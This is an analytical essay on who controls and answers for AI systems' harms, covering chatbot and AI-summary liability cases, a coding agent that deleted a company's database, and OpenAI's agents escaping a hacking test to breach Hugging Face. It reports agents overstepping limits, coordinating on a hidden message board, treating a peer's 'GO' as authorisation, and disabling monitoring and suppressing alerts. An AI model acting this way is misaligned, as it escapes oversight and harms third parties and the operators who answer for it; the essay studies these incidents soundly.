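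Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The airline chose the words if an employee scripted the answer, but if a language model composed it, perhaps nobody at the airline had seen it before Moffatt did. On the tribunal's reasoning, the airline would have been liable either way, so we cannot infer from its liability which happened.

The decision is better evidence of control over deployment. The airline could have tested the chatbot or taken it down. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline could therefore correct later answers, but only after a passenger had relied on the misleading one.

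### Google's AI Overviews

A German court has looked much more closely at who controls an AI system's words. In January 2026, somebody searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's search box had suggested. An AI-generated summary above the links described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies, although none of the linked pages did.

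On 28 May the Regional Court in Munich granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a related company had requested (LG München I, 2026). The interim ruling forbids Google from repeating the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awards no damages.

Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes direct from indirect interference with someone's rights. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and is liable only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. The court treated Google as a direct interferer because the summary reworded the results, organised them and added claims of its own. This form of liability does not require fault.

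The court held Google answerable for the AI's output partly because only Google could influence the AI it offered and the algorithms the AI used. It also thought Google could check a summary, at least by comparing it with its source pages. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained on 2 February. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google later argued that the text had disappeared after a revision through machine learning.

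The court also had a reason that did not depend on control. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had not made the false statements. The CJEU had worried about a similar gap between SCHUFA and the banks. The court in Google's case also rejected the argument that users should check AI answers, because the summary was complete in itself, like a newspaper headline, and carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

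Google mostly controls how often its summaries are wrong. Schneier estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower. At that rate, Google would need nearly a million people working at all times to spend one minute checking each wrong summary, and they would first have to know which ones were wrong. Google can reduce errors by improving the software, or end them by removing the feature.

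Vetrugno thinks the principle now applies to any company that deals with the public through a generative system. He cites rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as support, but the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a debate that is still emerging. The Munich court's point about influence is also harder to apply to other companies. Google introduced the AI and runs the search engine, whereas an airline that rents a language model cannot change how its developer trained it. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026).

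### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost the live database its product depended on. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the storage volume that held it. The deletion also erased the backups, which were stored too close to the database. According to Brinsa, the deletion took about nine seconds.

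The agent was working in a staging environment, where changes are tested before they reach customers, when it had a problem with a credential. In an unrelated file it found a token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, for PocketOS's cloud provider. The token let its holder delete production data, and the provider's platform did not require confirmation.

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Written rules only influence what an agent is likely to do. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction, because permissions limit what an agent can do. Brinsa's conclusion that access usually determines how much damage is possible seems right for this kind of harm.

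Nobody could realistically have stopped the agent within nine seconds. PocketOS and its cloud provider had control earlier, when they decided what the token could do and whether a deletion needed a second step. If nobody at PocketOS realised the agent could reach such a token, the company didn't know enough to use that control well.

### Can the software supplier be the employer's agent?

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of hiring software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so Workday argued that the law did not cover a software company.

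In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional hiring tasks of screening and rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court also let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) treats the case as an early sign that a supplier could be directly liable alongside its customers.

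"Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf. The alleged agent is Workday, which can be sued and which did the work through its software. The theory moves answerability toward the company that knows most about the screening, much as the SCHUFA judgment did. To find out who controlled a particular rejection, one would still need to know what the employer asked for and whether anyone there looked at the applicants the software ranked low.

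| Case | Who answered | Who set the behaviour | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Air Canada | Unknown, as the airline did not explain how the chatbot worked | Air Canada, by testing or removing it beforehand |
| Google's AI Overviews | Google, under an interim injunction | Google, through its algorithms, though nobody chose the words | Google, at the latest after the complaint |
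| PocketOS's database | PocketOS suffered the loss | Anthropic and Cursor shaped the agent; PocketOS wrote its safety rules | Nobody during the nine seconds; PocketOS or the cloud provider beforehand |
| Workday's screening | Undecided | Allegedly Workday, with requirements from employers | Employers, by reviewing rejections; Workday, by changing the software |

### Why vicarious liability fits badly

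If a human clerk had given Moffatt the wrong answer, vicarious liability would have been an obvious way to hold the airline liable. It is harder to apply to software. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that *respondeat superior* makes an employer liable only when the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so strictly speaking it commits no tort.

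A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable. LawAI objects that this comparison may lead courts to overlook the differences between AI systems and people. An AI system, for example, can give the same wrong answer to ten thousand customers in an afternoon, which a careless clerk could not. LawAI would prefer legal reasoning that treats AI systems in their own right, which is why it considers giving them duties.

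The doctrine also usually depends on control over how the work is done. A bakery that employs a driver can tell him which route to take, and is liable if he carelessly hits a cyclist on his round. If it hires an independent courier instead, the courier chooses the route and the bakery is generally not liable. Courts consider several factors to distinguish employees from contractors, but the right to control how the work is done has traditionally been central.

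A business that gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the steps resembles a courier's customer. But the business may also be able to rewrite the agent's instructions halfway through a task, read a log of everything it does and switch it off without notice, which is more control than any employer has over a driver. The answer therefore depends on whether a court counts control the business could have used or only the control it did use. The developer doesn't fit the role of employer well either, because it shaped how the agent works but does not know what job the agent is doing.

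Treating the agent as an independent contractor would leave a gap in liability because the agent, unlike a human courier, cannot be sued for its own carelessness. A court that wants the victim to receive some compensation will be tempted to relax the control test, and the more it does so, the less a finding of vicarious liability shows about who had control.

Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If companies could blame faulty AI, he argues, they would have an extra reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI. This is a good argument for making deployers liable, but it applies equally when the deployer had no idea what its agent was about to do. A law based on it would therefore be no evidence that deployers were in control.

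### Contracts that nobody has read

American contract law settled a version of this question before modern AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act or respond without a person reviewing what they do. Under the act, two such programs can make a contract with each other even if nobody was aware of their actions or the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is similarly not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

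Suppose a hotel lets an AI purchasing agent restock its linen, and overnight the agent accepts an offer from a supplier's sales program for 4,000 towels, ten times what the hotel needs. The hotel cannot escape the contract just because its staff were asleep. The Act gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing an extra zero with no chance to correct it. That does not help the hotel, because its own program made the mistake. The hotel would have to rely on the general law of mistake, as Quoine did in Singapore.

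The hotel is answerable for an act it does not control, and the legislators intended this. It accepts the risk by using the program. In their official comments, the drafters assumed that such a program was a tool that could do only what its programming allowed. They also recognized that AI might one day produce programs that learned from experience and acted autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

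Someone other than the user can also control whether an agent may act. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. According to PYMNTS, the court found that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a website's owner can stop an agent from making a purchase that the customer wants.

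Websites also want their terms to bind the human user when an agent acts for that user. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned suggest that developers work with these websites to show users the terms, ask them to accept, and log what they accepted. This could help users know something about what the agent is agreeing to. But if the agent visits forty sites in an hour, the user will probably accept the terms without reading them carefully.

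### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for consumer protection. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website. He rejected the idea that AI agents break loose and have wills of their own. When companies claim their systems escaped control, he said, the audit trails show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He added that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences (Townhall, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, 2026).

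Ferguson argued from control to answerability, saying that people should answer for the results because they gave the instructions. His claim about audit trails is one of fact, so it can be checked against the logs. These should show who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, advises companies to keep such records.

An instruction can be much broader than the act that follows it. The PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to fix a credential problem. If its log contained only a request to finish some work in the staging environment, Ferguson could correctly say that the agent had been told to act, and PocketOS could correctly say that nobody had told it to delete anything. The agent also broke its written rules, so it would be more accurate to say that it used access people had left within its reach than that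 it did what it was told.

The hammer comparison also does little to show who should answer for what the agent did. A carpenter chooses every blow, but the furniture shop's employee only asked for help with a complaint. It is unclear whether the employee, the shop or the developer was in the carpenter's position. A hammer's maker is not usually liable for what the carpenter does with it, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that same month that safety requires "the creators" to be liable for what they build.

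Ferguson himself has opposed holding the maker liable in some cases. In September 2024, when he was a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought that the supplier of a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law with it. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The government had directed the FTC in its AI Action Plan to make sure that earlier cases did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

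Ferguson's remarks don't create a new legal rule, but they may affect what the FTC does. Days later, the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories and the dangers their technology poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### What a deployer can foresee

The obvious objection to Ferguson is that a business using a general-purpose model cannot know what the model will do. The business did not train the model and cannot reliably inspect its reasoning, and the developer may replace it with a new version. Artzt and deVadoss add that harm usually comes from a combination of poor data, excessive authority, ambiguous instructions and weak rules about when to ask a person, rather than from one defective action. They consider oversight meaningful only if the person responsible has the information, authority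 and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

Artzt and deVadoss still want the organisation to be legally answerable. They argue that choosing to let an agent act without prior human review should create legal duties for the organisation. They and Ferguson would therefore often hold the same company liable, but they disagree about whether anyone directed the agent. Ferguson thinks someone did, whereas Artzt and deVadoss think the company gave up direction and should answer for that. A judgment against the company would fit both accounts.

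The reply is strong when it concerns a particular act but weaker when it concerns a kind of harm. PocketOS could hardly have predicted that its agent would delete that volume on that day, but anyone can predict that an agent with a token for deleting data may use it. A company can restrict the token without understanding the model. A chatbot's statements are harder to restrict, because it has to write sentences to work and almost any sentence might be false. The airline's best options would have been to limit the chatbot to quoting the airline's published policies or to have a person check its answers about refunds.

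Some acts by an agent might leave nobody liable. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why a supplier has not delivered, and the agent breaks into the supplier's computer system. The main US hacking law applies only to a person who accesses a computer intentionally, and neither the employee nor the agent's developer intended a break-in. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil has warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

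Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law. The supplier might still sue the employee's company for negligence, and California no longer lets a defendant argue that the AI itself caused the harm. But the supplier would have to show that the company was careless, for example by giving the agent tools it did not need. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution might neither have chosen the break-in nor have to answer for it.

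## Can a developer be fully answerable for agents it has lost control of?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers see this as the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

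This case is simpler than PocketOS or Workday in that no chain of companies stood between the developer and the harm. OpenAI trained the models, chose to run them with fewer safeguards than its products have, set their tasks and operated the test environment. If a company's answerability for AI agents ever implied that it controlled them, we would expect it to here.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the evidence about events inside the company comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge it, but much of what it published is unflattering, and it hired outside security advisers to check the key findings.

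| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff opened a security incident and took the affected system offline | The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board |
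| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | No change |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI could read about the attack but did not know its own part in it |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to start shutting the tests down | Security staff knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared what they had found | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the intruders |
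| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | |

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed in November.

A team at OpenAI had seen the most important warning signs six weeks before the tests resumed, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand what the agents had been doing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these leaders had formal authority over the tests but lacked the information they needed to use it well.

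The staff on call on 27 June came closest to having both. They knew which test the activity came from and that the agents were exchanging messages. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) counts their decision among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI took the affected system offline a week later, so it could shut it down. It blocked the faults it had found and resumed the tests two days after that.

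OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it writes that they "should have". In the report, OpenAI concedes that it had some causal control in May and June, and in the summary it comes close to conceding that it was at fault for not using that control.

OpenAI could not effectively stop its agents until after the harm to Hugging Face was complete. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, six days after the break-in had ended, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents got much further into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets from 14:43 onwards. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Had that rule applied, staff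 would have paused the tests by about 12:33, about two hours before the agents reached the secrets, but this would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face.

Monitoring the tests from the start might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI already used software that checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The alert of 27 June also shows that staff can receive a warning and let a test continue.

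Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut the intruders out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI could have switched off its tests at any time during those two and a half days, but nobody there knew they had a reason to. Hugging Face, the victim, was therefore the only company effectively able to stop the attack, and it did not know whom to hold answerable. According to Booth, it had reported the incident to the local police before it learned whose models were responsible.

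### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI and the state of California describe the discovery differently. OpenAI wrote in its statement of 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The technical report supports part of each version. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring and concerned OpenAI's systems, and nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its investigators had found traces that led back to OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*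 (Willison, 2026) gives much the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI at a security conference.

So OpenAI noticed by itself that its agents were out of bounds, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn what the agents had done. It had already contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

How much control OpenAI had depends on whose version is right. If OpenAI's is, it could stop its agents, but only slowly. If the state's is, OpenAI could not stop them until an outsider called, and an attack on a victim with weaker security might have gone on for much longer.

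### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, a company in OpenAI's position has not been able to defend itself in California by arguing that the agents did the hacking and it did not. A state law, AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), such a defendant may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

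Suppose a gardening company's robot mower drives through a neighbour's flower bed. Under the quoted words, the company can no longer argue that the mower chose its own route, but they remove no other argument and create no new kind of claim. The neighbour still has to prove whatever the claim normally requires. The company should still be able to argue that a dog had flattened the flowers first, that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that the neighbour had moved the marker that kept the mower on the lawn.

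The law makes a judgment weaker evidence of control. If a court had heard the autonomy defence and rejected it, an observer could at least have inferred that the judge thought a person was in charge. Now the judge never has to decide whether one was, and the company will lose even if the mower acted with complete autonomy, as long as the neighbour proves the rest of the case.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

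On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST was not the victim of the break-in, but it argues that OpenAI's unfair and unlawful practices forced the group to divert work and resources to responding to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST relies partly on California's computer crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Section 1714.46 helps LASST answer the objection that the agents acted alone, but it does not help prove that any person acted "knowingly".

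LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", where willful blindness means deliberately avoiding learning the truth. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. OpenAI's timeline supports a narrower claim, that some staff knew in May and June that agents were going where they should not. Nothing in the timeline indicates that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

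California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses it of unfair competition, for allegedly misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that endangers or obstructs the public, such as polluting a town's air. He is asking the court for an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, very little for a company of its size, but the penalty could be enormous if the court counts each customer it misled.

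The figure of 80 comes from the complaint, in which the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc reports that the complaint also describes intrusions into a software repository and Australian government websites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that the company had identified.

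In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other laboratories do have the problem. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. This is a reason to regulate them as well, but a poor defence for OpenAI, because a company that knows its whole industry has trouble containing agents has more reason to expect trouble itself.

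The nuisance claim could make OpenAI answerable without any finding that it can control its agents. In litigation over lead paint, California's courts have held that liability depends on whether a defendant created or helped to create a nuisance, not on whether it can end it.

### Foreseeable and out of control

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He also writes of OpenAI's "inability to control its AI models". These accusations seem to conflict, because if OpenAI could foresee the attack, it could presumably have prevented it, and a company that can prevent something is in control of it.

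The accusations do not conflict, because they concern different decisions. On 7 July OpenAI could still decide whether to resume the tests, with which safeguards, and behind what barriers. The claim of foreseeability is about how it used that control over deployment. During the attack, OpenAI no longer controlled what the agents did, because they chose steps that nobody there had selected or could veto.

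A kennel owner can be in the same position. His strongest dog digs under the fence, so he fills the hole and puts the dog back. That night it digs under another part of the fence and kills a neighbour's hens. The owner was asleep and could not have called it off. He could have predicted that it would get out again, though not where it would dig or whose hens it would find.

OpenAI's records contain good evidence that no person was directing the agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some other agents declined to take part. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to break into another company's servers. Ferguson's claim that agents do as they are instructed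 therefore fits the start of the test much better than the attack.

Repeated testing also makes an escape easier to foresee. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of letting an agent escape. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 tests, and more than 99% over 500. The developer can be nearly certain that an agent will escape without knowing which test it will happen in. The developer controls the odds, because it can run fewer tests or build better barriers, but it may have no control over what happens after an agent escapes.

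The 80 losses of control are weaker evidence of foreseeability than they look. OpenAI told the state about them after the attack, and it may have discovered many only in the reviews that followed. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The events of late May, 27 June and 5 July are better evidence, because people at OpenAI knew about them before the tests resumed.

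None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. OpenAI learned this only during its investigation, but it could presumably have checked earlier which tasks its models had never solved. It now says that agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible, and that some used riskier methods the longer they worked.

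OpenAI's best reply is that it had tested the barrier around the agents, and that they got past it through flaws nobody knew about. It could hardly have foreseen those particular flaws. But it was testing whether the agents could find and exploit software flaws, so it was unwise to rely on a barrier that would hold only if they did badly.

Foreseeability and loss of control also support each other in the state's case, because the serious charge is that OpenAI started something it had good reason to think it could not control. The break-in would have been a deliberate attack if OpenAI had directed the agents throughout, and closer to an accident if nobody could have foreseen it.

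### What a court could order

LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, so the company could repeat the events of July without clearly disobeying this order. A court could close that loophole by omitting "knowingly", but it would then demand a result that OpenAI cannot guarantee as long as it runs such tests.

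A California court does not normally punish people for contempt if they were unable to obey its order, so contempt is one of the few parts of the law that depends directly on whether someone had control. OpenAI would still struggle to plead inability, because it can always obey by not running the tests, though it may have no way to run them safely.

A complete halt would be the surest way to restore control. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to Lotz. A ban on hacking tests alone could leave OpenAI knowing less about the models it sells, because it uses those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. An order against one company would not affect agents at other laboratories.

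A court could instead forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests with reduced safeguards unless monitoring software is on, the agents' computers are isolated from the company's other systems, and a named person on duty has the authority to stop the test. OpenAI could obey such an order, and an inspector could check whether it had. The company has already adopted similar measures voluntarily. It now requires monitoring for tests of its most capable models when they use tools, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. An injunction might therefore change little at first. It would matter most if a rival later pulled ahead and OpenAI was tempted to relax these measures.

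The court could also make OpenAI explain itself. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A company can hand over a list of the times its agents escaped even if it cannot control them. With that list and the number of tests, the state could calculate the escape rate, which the figure of 80 alone does not give.

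Conditions that depend on monitoring are harder to rely on. Boone reports Bonta's point that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI could obey an order to switch on its monitoring software and still have agents that switch it off. The judge would do better to require regular drills with staged escapes, similar to the airline's planted wrong recommendations. If the staff on duty caught only 60 of 100 staged escapes, the judge would know that OpenAI did not yet control its agents, even though it had complied with the order to monitor them.

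## What happens to the person placed beside the machine to answer for it?

If a court ordered OpenAI to keep a named person on duty during its tests, the judge would know whom to question after the next escape, but that person might have been unable to prevent it. For decades, companies have put people beside automatic machines in cockpits, control rooms and test cars, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how much those people could do.

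The person placed beside the machine often takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She wrote about how the press and the public assign blame, not about legal liability, but she thinks these perceptions can influence accident reports and the law.

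### Keeping the duty and losing the means

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer classed its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

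American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot counts as having worked correctly, and only the pilot can have failed. After Air France Flight 447 crashed, American news reports focused on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

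The pilots kept the formal duty to intervene, but they had to carry it out quickly and with misleading information. An airline supervisor who has so many refund claims that each gets under a minute is in a similar position. The habit of trusting the machine is harder to notice because it grows as the machine improves. A clerk who checks 60 files a day from a program that makes one mistake in 1,200 would find a mistake about once every twenty working days. On the other nineteen, she would find nothing and come to see checking as a waste of time.

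Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software before the accidents became widely known. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people can see the person involved but not the software's part.

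### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records in detail who could have done what. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in a related damages case.

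| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second, with no alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
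| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

Every time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing track of where Herzberg was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. When the alert sounded, the car was about twelve feet from Herzberg.

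Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a later closed-course test, a standard model of the same car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On either account, she could have stopped the car but didn't, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

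But Uber had made Vasquez's failure more likely. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and the remaining driver had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors.

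The criminal law treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, she concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber was still answerable in part, since it settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

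Uber's changes after the crash suggest that it had some control over the outcome, though someone who knew only about the conviction would probably conclude that only Vasquez did. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. Uber could have taken at least some of these steps before the crash, but Vasquez could not have taken any of them.

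### Benavides v Tesla

Civil juries can divide fault, so they can recognise a driver's mistake without excusing the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

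In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owes $243 million.

The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, but its percentages do not measure how far either party could have changed the outcome. McGee could have braked that evening, and nobody at Tesla could have done it for him. Tesla also argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. But Tesla had decided years earlier which roads Autopilot would work on and how strictly the car would check that the driver was paying attention. The payments do not follow the percentages, because they include punitive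 damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Establishing who had control also depends on who holds the records. Witnesses can describe what a driver did, but the software's maker often holds the record of what the software did. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.

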